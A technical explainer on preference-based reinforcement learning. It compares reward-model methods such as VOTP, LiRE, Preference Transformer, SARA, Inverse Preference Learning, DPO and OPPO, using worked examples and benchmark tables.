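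They also prove a bound on the reward model's expected loss on new pairs. One term in the bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows, whether or not a judge labelled them. Another term, ηΩ, does not shrink with more pairs. Here η is the share of wrong pseudo-labels and Ω is the largest possible loss on a pair. If η is 0.126, as in the robot-hand tests, and the model never gives an answer a probability below 0.01, then Ω is 4.6 and ηΩ is 0.58. A model that gives both answers in every pair equal probability has a loss of 0.69, so the bound guarantees little at this error rate.

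VOTP breaks the feedback loop by labelling clips without the reward model. A network trained on videos of everyday human activity turns each clip into a list of numbers. *Optimal transport* then matches the unlabelled clips to the labelled ones in a way that minimizes the total distance between matched clips. A clip can be split between several matches, but every labelled clip must receive the same total share.

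For example, suppose the judge preferred clip A to clip B, and the program must label a pair X and Y. The matching assigns 0.4 to X and A, 0.1 to X and B, 0.1 to Y and A, and 0.4 to Y and B. The evidence that X resembles the winner and Y the loser is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the evidence for the reverse is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference is 0.15 out of a possible 0.25, so the score is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 in favour of X. When there are more labelled pairs, the program adds up this evidence over all of them and keeps only the pseudo-labels that score above a threshold.

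In the ten-label test, VOTP beat both SURF and zero reward on all eight tasks. A real robot arm trained with five human labels lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts with VOTP, compared with 5 of 10 without pseudo-labels. However, VOTP is limited by its video features, so it may copy the wrong label when two clips look alike but differ in a way that matters to the judge, such as the force of a grip. It also needs a suitable threshold, which Luu and colleagues chose separately for different tasks.

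*PerSPL* (2026), which learns the preferences of individual users, takes pseudo-labels from its reward model and restarts that model from random weights before each round. The first round uses only real labels, and each later round uses pseudo-labels recomputed at the end of the previous one. Restarting prevents early mistakes from persisting in the weights, but they can still persist through the pseudo-labels.

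### LiRE: more pairs from each judgement

LiRE (Listwise Reward Estimation), the method that Choi and colleagues introduced with their new datasets, gets extra labels from the judge's own answers. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, LiRE infers that A is better than C. It builds a ranked list as follows:

1. The list starts with one random clip from the archive.
2. The judge compares a new clip with one from the middle of the list.
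3. If the new clip is better, the search continues in the upper half, and if it is worse, in the lower half. If the two are equally good, the new clip joins the other's group.
4. Once the clip has its place, the program draws another one.

Ranking a list of eight clips takes at most 17 judgements and gives 28 pairs. In the main experiments, each list had a limit of 100 judgements, which was enough to rank about 47 clips and gave about 11 pairs per judgement. With independent pairs, 100 judgements would cover 200 clips but give only 100 pairs.

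Choi and colleagues argue that a list ranking A above B and B above C also conveys how strong a preference is, because A must lead C by more than B does. But the list contains only the order, so clips with total rewards of 10, 9 and 1 produce the same list as clips with total rewards of 10, 2 and 1.

LiRE also replaces the usual Bradley–Terry formula with a linear one,

P(A preferred to B) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)),

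where every step's reward lies between 0 and 2. Totals of 3 and 1 then give a probability of 0.75. Adding a constant to every step changes this probability, so comparisons of equally long clips can help to determine the constant, which they cannot do under the usual formula. Multiplying every reward by the same factor changes nothing.

LiRE changes both the questions and the formula, so its headline results do not show which change helped. The table separates the two changes and gives success rates averaged over eight Meta-World tasks with 500 scripted judgements (calculated from the individual results). Training on the true reward averaged 86.1.

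| Passes over the training pairs | Independent pairs, usual formula | Ranked lists, usual formula | Independent pairs, linear formula | Ranked lists, linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40.4 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 74.8 |
| 5,000 | 56.7 | 74.6 | not reported | 81.0 |

After 300 passes, ranked lists alone added 5.5 points under the usual formula, less than the linear formula added on its own. After 5,000 passes, they added 17.9 points. So the lists help, but part of LiRE's large advantage in the main comparison came from the formula and from stopping the other methods' training early.

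Human judgements gave a similar result on a button-pressing task, where one of the researchers made 200 judgements for each method. Success rose from 38.0% with independent pairs to 78.3% with ranked lists under the usual formula, and from 43.3% to 90.7% under the linear formula. In Luu and colleagues' ten-label test, LiRE beat SURF on all eight tasks, but it scored only 52.1 on the medium-replay hopper recordings, compared with 91.1 for VOTP.

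One wrong answer can mislabel many inferred pairs. Suppose a new clip is better than all 46 clips in the list, but the judge ranks it below the middle one. It then ends up below at least 23 worse clips, and all those pairs get the wrong label. In practice, LiRE tolerated random errors fairly well. On a lever-pulling task, it did better with 30% of the answers wrong than independent pairs did with none wrong, when both used the linear formula.

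Ties are another source of error. The scripted judge called two clips equal if their totals differed by less than 12.5. If the judge compares clips with totals of 100 and 120 only with a clip that totals 110, all three can end up in one group. LiRE then labels the 100 and 120 clips as equal, although the judge would have preferred the 120 clip.

LiRE cannot be applied to independent pairs that have already been collected. Each of its questions depends on the previous answers, so it needs a judge who is still available, and several people cannot work on the same list at once. In a typical stored dataset, 500 comparisons involve up to 1,000 different clips, each judged only once. If A beat B and C beat D, we cannot tell how A compares with C.

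Choi and colleagues report that 200 new judgements with LiRE gave better policies on most tasks than 1,000 independent pairs. The average success rate was 66.1% with LiRE and 43.8% with the independent pairs. Only LiRE used the linear formula in that comparison, so the lists alone may not account for the difference. An existing dataset gives extra pairs without new judgements only if its comparisons share clips. Bayesian REX, for example, got its 66 pairs from a full ranking of 12 recordings.

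## A transformer as the model of the judge: Preference Transformer

Data augmentation gives a reward model more pairs to learn from but doesn't change the assumptions about how a person chooses between two clips. Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops two of those assumptions: that rewards are Markovian and that every step counts equally.

A double backflip illustrates the problem with Markovian rewards. The hopper robot passes through nearly the same position at nearly the same speed once in each rotation. A judge who wants two rotations will count the second pass as a success and the first as halfway there, but a Markovian reward has to score them almost equally. A designer could add a rotation counter to the state, but only if they knew in advance that rotations matter.

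Equal weighting fails when a few moments determine the judge's choice. If a four-legged robot walks well for two seconds and then flips onto its back, the judge will probably base the choice on the flip. Kim and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which video game players took longer to react in states that could lead to a large reward or penalty.

Their model gives a clip A with H steps the score

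G(A) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

and then uses these scores in the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the total rewards.

The reward r_t can depend on everything in the clip up to step t. The *importance weight* w_t can depend on the whole clip, including later steps, because it may only become clear later that a turn was decisive. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the model reduces to the standard one.

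### How the network computes rewards and weights

A *transformer* is the kind of neural network behind most language models. Its main operation, *attention*, combines information from different positions in a sequence, using weights that the network computes from the sequence itself. Preference Transformer processes a clip as follows:

1. A *causal* transformer reads the states and actions in order. Its output for step t is a list of 256 numbers that depends only on steps 1 to t.
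2. A second layer, the preference attention layer, converts each of these lists into two further lists, a *query* and a *key*, and one single number. That number is the reward r_t.
3. For each step i, this layer takes the dot product of step i's query with the key of every step in the clip. It raises e to each result and divides by their sum, which gives shares that add up to 1.
4. The weight w_t is the average share that step t receives from all the steps.

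Suppose clip A has three steps with rewards of 0, 1 and 4. The dot products of step 1's query with the three keys are 0, 0 and 1.1. Raising e to these powers gives about 1, 1 and 3, so the shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The table adds invented shares for the other two queries.

| Query from | Share of step 1 | Share of step 2 | Share of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Step 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
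| Step 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average (the weight) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Clip A's score is 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.6. If clip B has a reward of 2 at every step, its score is 2 whatever its weights are, so the model gives a probability of 0.65 that A is preferred. With equal weights of one third, A's score would be 1.67 and the probability would be 0.42.

The labels are little help in telling whether a moment has a high weight or a high reward, because the score contains only their products. In the example, these are 0, 0.2 and 2.4, and equal weights with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 7.2 would give the same products. An additive constant in the reward is also harder to determine than in the standard model. Because the weights add up to 1, adding a constant to every reward raises every clip's score by that constant, so even comparisons between clips of different lengths cannot reveal it.

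After training, the network scores the whole archive. At each recorded step, its input is only the most recent 100 steps (the length of a training clip), and the last r_t becomes the reward for that step. *PrefO2O* (2026) still uses this kind of sliding window to get step rewards from a model that scores whole segments.

### Results with the researchers' own judgements

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 12 sets of recordings. For each set, they judged 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of clips themselves, which took ten minutes or less for most sets. They then used implicit Q-learning to train policies on the scored recordings, with eight runs for each result, and compared Preference Transformer with an ordinary Markovian network and with the recurrent network, which weights all steps equally.

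The largest differences were in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal. "Play" recordings use hand-picked goals, and "diverse" recordings use random starting points and goals.

| Maze recordings | Human labels | True reward | Ordinary network | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 100 | 73.88 | 31.13 | 62.88 | 70.13 |
| Medium, diverse | 100 | 68.13 | 19.38 | 20.13 | 65.25 |
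| Large, play | 1,000 | 48.75 | 24.25 | 14.13 | 42.38 |
| Large, diverse | 1,000 | 44.38 | 5.88 | 0.00 | 19.63 |
| Average | | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |

The gaps were smaller elsewhere. On the four hopper and walker datasets, most of Preference Transformer's lead over the ordinary network came from the medium-replay hopper recordings, where Preference Transformer scored 84.5 and the ordinary network scored 11.6. On the other three datasets, they averaged 83.5 and 79.4. On four datasets for a robot arm, they averaged 74.7 and 72.8, a difference well within the variation between runs.

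These experiments do not show how much the importance weights contribute. The recurrent network scored lower, but it lacks the weights and is also a different kind of network, so either difference could explain the result. The evidence that the weights pick out the right moments is mainly visual. In two plotted clips from the large maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. The rewards instead rose as the robot approached the goal and stayed low when it got stuck and flipped.

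The best-known demonstration, the hopper's double backflip, did not use a fixed dataset. The hopper first explored for 10,000 steps in the live simulator. The researchers then labelled 100 pairs of clips in each of three rounds, and the policy kept training and producing new behaviour between rounds. From these 300 labels the hopper learned to perform a sequence of double backflips, which a policy trained with a Markovian reward failed to learn. This result supports using history-dependent rewards, but the researchers could correct the reward model during training, as in Christiano and colleagues' loop.

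### What reaches the policy

When Preference Transformer scores the archive, it keeps only the rewards and discards the importance weights. In the three-step example, the preference model scores clip A above clip B, by 2.6 to 2. But the plain rewards add up to 5 for A and 6 for B, so a policy trained on them without discounting would favour B. The weights can therefore help the policy only indirectly, by affecting the rewards the preference model learns. Kim and colleagues left other uses of the weights to future work, such as choosing more informative questions or weighting the updates in Q-learning.

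The policy learner also assumes that rewards are Markovian, even though Preference Transformer's rewards depend on earlier steps. Hejna and Sadigh call this combination "theoretically inconsistent". Suppose an action in mid-air earns 4 when the hopper has completed one rotation and 0 when it has completed two. If the state is the same in both cases and the two cases are equally common in the recordings, Q-learning treats the reward as 2, and the policy has to act the same way in both.

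Kim and colleagues tried to address this by giving the policy and value functions the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input. Scores fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the mazes and from 83.7 to 76.9 on the hopper and walker datasets. They attribute the drop to implicit Q-learning, whose settings had been tuned for Markovian tasks. One extra number may also be too little to convey the relevant history.

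Other methods also handle history, but each changes the problem. *PAWS* (2026) avoids assigning credit to each step. It estimates an advantage for a whole segment and weights the segment by the exponential of that advantage, much as AWR does with single actions. *RLAF* (2025) proves that a policy learned from preferences can be nearly optimal for a history-dependent goal, but its labels come from an automaton, a small program that tracks progress through the task. Its proof also requires enough exploration, which a fixed archive does not allow.

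### A better-tuned Markovian model

Kim and colleagues compared Preference Transformer with a weak version of the ordinary network. Hejna and Sadigh tuned the ordinary network and trained it on cropped clips with the same human labels, which raised the score on the mixed medium and expert hopper recordings from 57.75 to 103.0. Over the eight hopper, walker and robot-arm datasets, their version averaged 83.7, compared with 79.2 for Preference Transformer and 67.6 for Kim and colleagues' version of the ordinary network. The full method uses about 2.9 million parameters with Preference Transformer and 0.35 million with the ordinary network.

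This result is better read as a tie than a defeat for the transformer. Without the mixed hopper recordings, where Preference Transformer's scores varied widely between runs, the averages are 81.0 and 80.7. Hejna and Sadigh tuned only the ordinary network and took the transformer's results from the original paper. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 81.5 on the eight datasets, so a better reward model also had little room to improve the scores.

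According to Hejna and Sadigh, Preference Transformer cannot use cropping because its rewards depend on history. If a crop removes the first of two backflips, the model has to learn the reward for the second from a clip that appears to contain only one.

Hejna and Sadigh did not test the mazes, so their results do not challenge Preference Transformer's largest lead. But *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a different problem with the maze results. The AntMaze recordings are based on a new random goal in each episode, while a bug in the test environment keeps the goal in one place. When An and colleagues corrected this, implicit Q-learning with the true reward scored between 1.5 and 14.5, down from between 55 and 66. The bug affects every reward model, so it does not explain why the transformer beat the others, but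 it makes the scores a poor guide to how well any of them would do on the intended task.

An and colleagues also re-ran Preference Transformer on the original human labels, as did Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*. The table compares their results with the original ones and with both versions of the ordinary network. For the walker's medium-replay recordings, An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 labels.

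| Recordings | Transformer, Kim and colleagues | Transformer, An and colleagues | Transformer, Rajaram and colleagues | Ordinary network, Kim and colleagues | Ordinary network, Hejna and Sadigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 84.5 | 59.7 | 74.5 | 11.6 | 70.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 69.0 | 67.8 | 89.6 | 57.8 | 103.0 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.3 | 43.3 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 68.8 |
| Walker, mixed | 110.1 | 109.8 | 109.7 | 108.3 | 109.1 |

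On the medium-replay hopper dataset, the three results for the same method differ by up to 25 points. The standard deviation across runs was 4 in the original paper but 26 and 21 in the re-runs. An and colleagues found that with 200 labels on this dataset, the policy learned to stand still.

They also noticed that a preference predictor built on the same transformer could give very different answers for two clips that overlapped almost completely. To fix this, they penalized such pairs by (P − 0.5)², where P is the predicted probability that one clip is preferred to the other. Adding this penalty to Preference Transformer raised the average on two kitchen tasks from 44.1 to 49.4.

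### Taking the weights from a demonstration

If comparisons alone cannot identify the important moments, another source of information might. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a single expert demonstration. For each step in a labelled clip, their program finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and records the distance d_t. The weight of the step is

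w_t = e^(−d_t/τ) / Σ_k e^(−d_k/τ),

where the sum runs over all steps in the clip and the temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ = 0.7, distances of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A very high τ makes the weights equal.

These fixed weights replace the learned ones in the preference formula. The reward comes from an ordinary Markovian network, so it fits the policy learner's assumptions.

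Once the preferred clip has the higher total, the standard loss pushes the two clips apart more and more weakly. Gao and colleagues overstate this by saying that the loss stops pushing at that point, which they argue makes the learned rewards too flat. The length of the clips helps to explain the flatness. Over 100 steps, a difference of only 0.05 per step adds up to 5, which already gives the preferred clip a probability of 0.993, so the network can fit the label without learning which steps mattered. In a task where the robot unplugs a peg, more than 40% of the recorded steps had a true reward below 0.05 on a normalised scale, but the ordinary network gave most steps a reward of around 0.4 to 0.5. The weighted version came much closer to the true distribution.

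Gao and colleagues compared the methods on eight Meta-World tasks, using recordings that Choi and colleagues built to make performance depend more on the learned reward. The table shows average success rates in percent over five runs, calculated from the individual results. This adaptation of D-REX uses the same expert demonstration to create extra pairs in which the demonstration is ranked above an ordinary recording.

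| Method | Uses a demonstration | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 45.2 | 42.5 |
| Preference Transformer | No | 34.4 | 39.0 |
| LiRE | No | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| D-REX | Yes | 47.2 | 44.9 |
| Search-based weights | Yes | 62.1 | 68.7 |

Preference Transformer did worse than the ordinary network here, and it never succeeded on one of the two sweeping tasks. This is stronger evidence against it than the tie on the older datasets, because the reward matters more in these tasks. But the labels appear to be scripted, which suits a Markovian model. With 200 human labels, Preference Transformer's success rate rose from 0.8% to 19.2% on closing a box but fell from 54.4% to 39.2% on the other sweeping task. Search-based weights reached 56.4% and 70.0% on the same two tasks with the human labels. The test with human labels did not include the ordinary network, so it does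 not show whether the transformer does better than a simple model when people supply the labels.

The comparison with D-REX suggests that the search-based method gains from how it uses the demonstration, not just from having one. But similarity to an expert is only a rough substitute for importance. When a robot drops an object, that moment looks nothing like the demonstration, so it gets a low weight even if it is why the judge rejected the clip. The method may also undervalue a good solution that differs from the expert's.

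According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Verma and Metcalf instead take the weights from the attention of a transformer that models how the environment's states change. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, adds a second loss that pushes each step's reward towards its weighted share of the clip's total. Each step's importance then becomes part of its reward and so affects the policy, which does not happen in Preference Transformer. But when Gao and colleagues tried this loss with their own weights and 200 labels, it averaged 36.0% on three tasks, compared with 60.7% for the weighted sum. They suggest that the two losses conflict.

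The end of a clip may need separate treatment, however the model weights the steps. A hopper that has moved far but is about to fall has earned a high total reward, yet a person can see that it will fall. *SP3O* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge also estimates how well the behaviour would continue after the clip ends. This requires less of the judge than the regret model, in which the judge needs some idea of the best possible behaviour.

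### SARA: similarity to the preferred clips

Rajaram and colleagues address wrong labels by giving up the Bradley–Terry model altogether. Their method, SARA (Similarity as Reward Alignment), splits up the labelled pairs and puts all the preferred clips into one set and all the rejected clips into another. Clips from tied pairs go into both. It then works as follows:

1. A transformer converts each clip into a list of numbers.
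2. The program randomly divides each set into two halves, and a second transformer summarises each half as one list.
3. Training makes the two summaries of preferred clips similar to each other, does the same for the rejected clips, and makes the preferred and rejected summaries different. The program draws new halves in every pass through the data.
4. After training, the network summarises the whole preferred set. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between this summary and the behaviour up to that step, a number between −1 and 1.

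In SARA, a mislabelled clip has limited influence because it is one of many in its set and looks unlike most of the others, whereas a single wrong label can have a large influence under the Bradley–Terry model. However, SARA discards which clip beat which. If two excellent clips are paired, one ends up among the rejected clips even though the judge made no mistake.

Rajaram and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the human labels on six D4RL datasets: the four hopper and walker sets and two from a robot kitchen. The table gives averages over the six, calculated from the individual results, with eight runs each. The middle column gives results for a version of Preference Transformer that ignores the labels that fit its predictions worst, up to 30% in each training step.

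| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | Ignoring the worst-fitting labels | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 70.7 |

With the original labels, SARA and Preference Transformer did about equally well. When 20% of the labels were flipped, SARA lost almost nothing, while Preference Transformer lost about ten points, mostly on the two hopper datasets. Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's advantage over all 24 combinations of dataset and error rate is statistically significant, but the test treats results at four error rates on the same recordings as independent evidence.

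SARA's stability may come partly from the recordings. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 76.2, slightly less than SARA with a fifth of the labels wrong. On the mixed walker recordings, SARA scored 109.0 with 40% of the labels flipped, but plain copying scored 103.0 on the same recordings in Li and colleagues' tests. Rajaram and colleagues list using only D4RL as a limitation.

They also measured how well the learned rewards correlate with the true rewards at each step. With unflipped labels on the medium-replay hopper recordings, Preference Transformer and SARA had correlations of 0.04 and 0.39, and their policies scored 74.5 and 84.7, respectively. So a reward almost unrelated to the true one at each step still led to a fairly good policy. Potential shaping and the survival instinct may each explain part of this, but the experiment did not include a zero-reward control.

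Random flips are also simpler than real disagreement, in which some people consistently prefer speed and others stability. *PrefMoE* (2026) argues that most reward models, including those based on transformers, wrongly treat all labels as coming from one consistent source. It uses several expert sub-networks within a transformer and routes each input among them, so that they can represent different standards of judgement.

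## Removing the reward network: Inverse Preference Learning

Preference Transformer made the reward model larger and more flexible, whereas Hejna and Sadigh removed it. In a two-stage method, a reward network learns from the comparisons, a Q-function learns from the predicted rewards, and a policy learns from the Q-function, so errors in the reward network carry over to the Q-function and the policy. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) fits the Q-function directly to the comparisons and computes the rewards from that Q-function.

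### From Q-values back to rewards

For a given policy, the *Bellman equation* connects rewards and Q-values:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′),

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is its value, the average Q-value of the actions that the policy takes there. If chance affects the next state, V(s′) stands for the average over the possibilities. Q-learning normally starts from the reward and computes Q. Moving one term to the other side gives the reverse calculation, the *inverse Bellman operator*:

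r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ V(s′).

If an action has a Q-value of 5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the next state is worth 4, the implied reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The formula also recovers the rewards at the maze junction from the first section. Turning left had a Q-value of 9 and led onto the circuit, which is worth 10, so its implied reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Turning right had a Q-value of 1 and led to a dead end worth 0, so its implied reward is 1.

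For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, and vice versa. Hejna and Sadigh prove this by writing the rewards and Q-values as vectors related by r = (I − γP)Q, where P contains the probabilities of moving from each state and action to each next state and action. Since γ is below 1, I − γP has an inverse, so two different Q-functions can't imply the same rewards. A separate reward network would therefore duplicate information already in the Q-function.

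IPL puts the implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and clip A has two steps with Q-values of 5 and 3.8, followed by states worth 4 and 3. The implied rewards are 1.4 and 1.1, which add up to 2.5. If clip B's implied rewards add up to 0.9, the model gives A a 0.83 probability of being preferred. Training adjusts the Q-network to lower the usual cross-entropy loss.

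This calculation works for any policy, even a bad one, but IPL needs the Q-values of the best policy. It therefore keeps updating V with a rule from an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, which is implicit Q-learning in the main experiments. That algorithm fits V to the Q-values of recorded actions, weighting errors by 0.7 where Q is above V and by 0.3 where Q is below it. If two equally common actions have Q-values of 2 and 6, V settles at 4.8 instead of 4, closer to the better action's Q-value.

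### The penalty on large rewards

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences between equally long clips, but in a task that never ends it shifts every Q-value and state value by c / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, both rise by 10. The step from the first example then has a Q-value of 15 and leads to a state with a value of 14, so its implied reward is 15 − 12.6 = 2.4 instead of 1.4. Many reinforcement learning algorithms gradually raise the Q-values until they reach those of the best policy. If the implied rewards can also keep rising without worsening the fit to the preference data, the Q-values may never stop rising.

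IPL therefore adds λ times the average squared implied reward to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rewards of 2.4 and 1.4 differ by as much as rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, but their average squares are 3.86 and 0.25, so the penalty favours the second pair. It also discourages rewards that jump sharply between nearly identical states. The penalty pulls the average reward towards zero, so in tasks where episodes can end early, the penalty rather than the judge largely determines how much an ordinary extra step is worth.

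IPL also applies the penalty to recorded steps without labels. The penalty on each of these steps is λ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))². Ordinary Q-learning would minimise the same squared difference if the step's reward were zero. The penalty therefore carries value backwards through the unlabelled recordings, but it also pulls their rewards towards zero. A two-stage method instead gives these steps the rewards that its reward network predicts.

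### The training loop and its guarantee

On the hopper and walker tasks, each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws 8 labelled pairs, crops them, and draws 256 steps from the unlabelled recordings.
2. It updates Q, using the preference loss on the labelled pairs and the penalty on both kinds of data.
3. It updates V on both kinds of data.
4. It updates the policy on both kinds of data, giving each recorded action a weight of e^(β(Q − V)), where β is a chosen constant. This is the weighting that AWR uses, since Q − V is the action's advantage.

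The unlabelled recordings are optional. The clips must include the state that follows each action, because the implied reward depends on that state's value.

Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the best policy for the reward function that minimises the preference loss plus the penalty. A two-stage method with the same penalty would look for the same reward function. The proof assumes that the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, and that the borrowed algorithm converges to the best policy for any fixed reward. It also requires the loss to have a single minimum, which a squared penalty ensures if it covers every state and action. In each round, the Q-function comes to imply this reward function under the current policy, and then the policy improves. The theorem does not cover the experiments, because they use neural networks and penalise only recorded steps. It also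 does not limit how far the fitted reward may be from the judge's true one.

### Scores, spread and size

The table compares IPL with Hejna and Sadigh's retuned Markovian network on Kim and colleagues' human labels. The last column shows IPL without the penalty.

| Recordings | True reward | Ordinary network, retuned | IPL | IPL, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.06 | 70.20 | 73.57 | 10.41 |
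| Hopper, mixed | 73.55 | 103.0 | 74.52 | 52.81 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 73.11 | 68.79 | 59.92 | 4.85 |
| Walker, mixed | 107.8 | 109.1 | 108.51 | 58.77 |
| Lifting a cube, skilled operators | 96.75 | 98.84 | 97.60 | 85.2 |
| Lifting a cube, mixed operators | 86.75 | 90.04 | 87.20 | 52.60 |
| Moving a can, skilled operators | 74.50 | 76.40 | 74.8 | 25.4 |
| Moving a can, mixed operators | 56.25 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 13.8 |

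According to the paper, IPL matched or beat the ordinary network on six of the eight tasks, counting scores within 5% of each other as equal. It scored strictly higher on only two, the medium-replay hopper and moving a can with mixed operators. Its average was 4.5 points below the ordinary network's, mainly because of the mixed hopper recordings.

Without the penalty, IPL's average falls from 79.2 to 38.0. Hejna and Sadigh attribute this to implied rewards that keep growing until the Q-values explode. On the two medium-replay datasets, IPL without the penalty scores 10.41 and 4.85, lower than Li and colleagues scored by copying the recordings. The exact strength of the penalty mattered less on many tasks, although Hejna and Sadigh used λ = 0.5 for the hopper and walker and 4 for the robot arm.

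The paper also describes IPL's results as more consistent. IPL's standard deviation between runs averaged 4.8 over the eight tasks, compared with 8.23 for the ordinary network. But nearly all the difference comes from the medium-replay hopper recordings, where the standard deviation was 35.0 for the ordinary network and 6.7 for IPL. On the other seven tasks, the averages were 4.4 for the ordinary network and 4.5 for IPL.

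The next table covers the Meta-World tests that used only labelled clips, with scripted labels. It gives success rates averaged over five tasks, calculated from the individual results at the best point of each learning curve.

| Comparisons | Ordinary network | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| 1,000 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| 2,000 | 46.3 | 55.1 |
| 4,000 | 60.3 | 62.6 |

The gap at 2,000 comparisons comes mostly from the plate-sliding task, where the ordinary network scored 23.9. It scored 57.2 on the same task with half as many labels, so some of its runs at 2,000 probably failed for other reasons.

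IPL uses about 279,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Preference Transformer but only a fifth fewer than the ordinary network. To test whether size matters, Hejna and Sadigh shrank IPL and the ordinary network to about 14,000 parameters each. IPL's layers were wider at that size because it had fewer networks. On the drawer-opening task, IPL succeeded in 90% to 99.5% of attempts and the ordinary network in 13% to 18%. On the button-pressing task, however, the ordinary network did better at every number of labels.

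IPL also removes the choice of how long to train the reward network, which can otherwise overfit or underfit. But it introduces an instability that the paper calls a core limitation. A two-stage method freezes the reward before training the policy. In IPL, both change throughout training, because the same Q-function must fit the comparisons and track the improving policy. Scores often peaked before the end of the million training steps. With early stopping, IPL would have beaten Preference Transformer on the medium-replay hopper recordings, but choosing when to stop requires trials in the environment.

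### Direct preference optimisation as the one-step case

For language models, a reward model can be very large, so removing it saves much more. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) at about the same time as Hejna and Sadigh. DPO follows from IPL if we treat a prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. There is then no next state, so the value term disappears and the reward equals the Q-value.

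The usual goal in this setting is a high reward without moving too far from a *reference model*, typically the model as it was before preference training. For a prompt x and response y, the best policy for this goal is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here β sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

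r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The logarithms of the ratios to 0.5 are 0.38 and −0.62, and their difference is 1, exactly the difference in reward. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, the loss is therefore

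−ln logistic(β ln(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β ln(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))).

DPO training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, adjusting them more when the current model ranks them wrongly. It doesn't require generating any responses. DPO also doesn't need IPL's penalty to determine the constant, because rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same best policy.

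The cancellation requires both responses to answer the same prompt. Robot clips usually start from different states, so IPL has to keep the value terms. DPO also needs a reference model close to the one that generated the stored responses. If the original model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred responses. With language models of up to 6 billion parameters, they found that DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) names simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main advantages.

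*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) removes the reward model but keeps reinforcement learning. It trains a value model on the same comparisons, freezes it, and uses it to guide the policy. On three chat benchmarks, this approach matched or beat the leading methods.

### OPPO: a description of ideal behaviour

IPL still derives a reward for every step. OPPO (Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization), which Kang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Reward*, instead learns a list of numbers, z\*, that describes the behaviour the judge would like best. It works as follows:

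1. An encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers z.
2. A transformer policy receives z and learns to reproduce the recorded actions.
3. For each labelled pair, training moves z\* towards the preferred recording's list and away from the rejected one's. It adjusts the encoder at the same time.
4. After training, the policy acts with z\* as its input.

The loss in the third step is max(d(z\*, z⁺) − d(z\*, z⁻) + m, 0), where d is a distance, z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists for the preferred and rejected recordings, and m is a margin. If the margin is 1, distances of 2 to z⁺ and 5 to z⁻ give a loss of 0, while distances of 4 and 3.5 give a loss of 1.5.

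The first two steps use no labels, so OPPO needs a large archive to learn how to reproduce different behaviours. To check whether z\* matters, Kang and colleagues replaced it with the lists for the highest- and lowest-return recordings. On the walker's medium-replay recordings, the policy scored 71.7 with z\*, 55.7 with the best recording's list and 6.8 with the worst one's. On the mixed walker recordings, the corresponding scores were 105.0, 106.5 and 93.4, so the preferences made little difference there.

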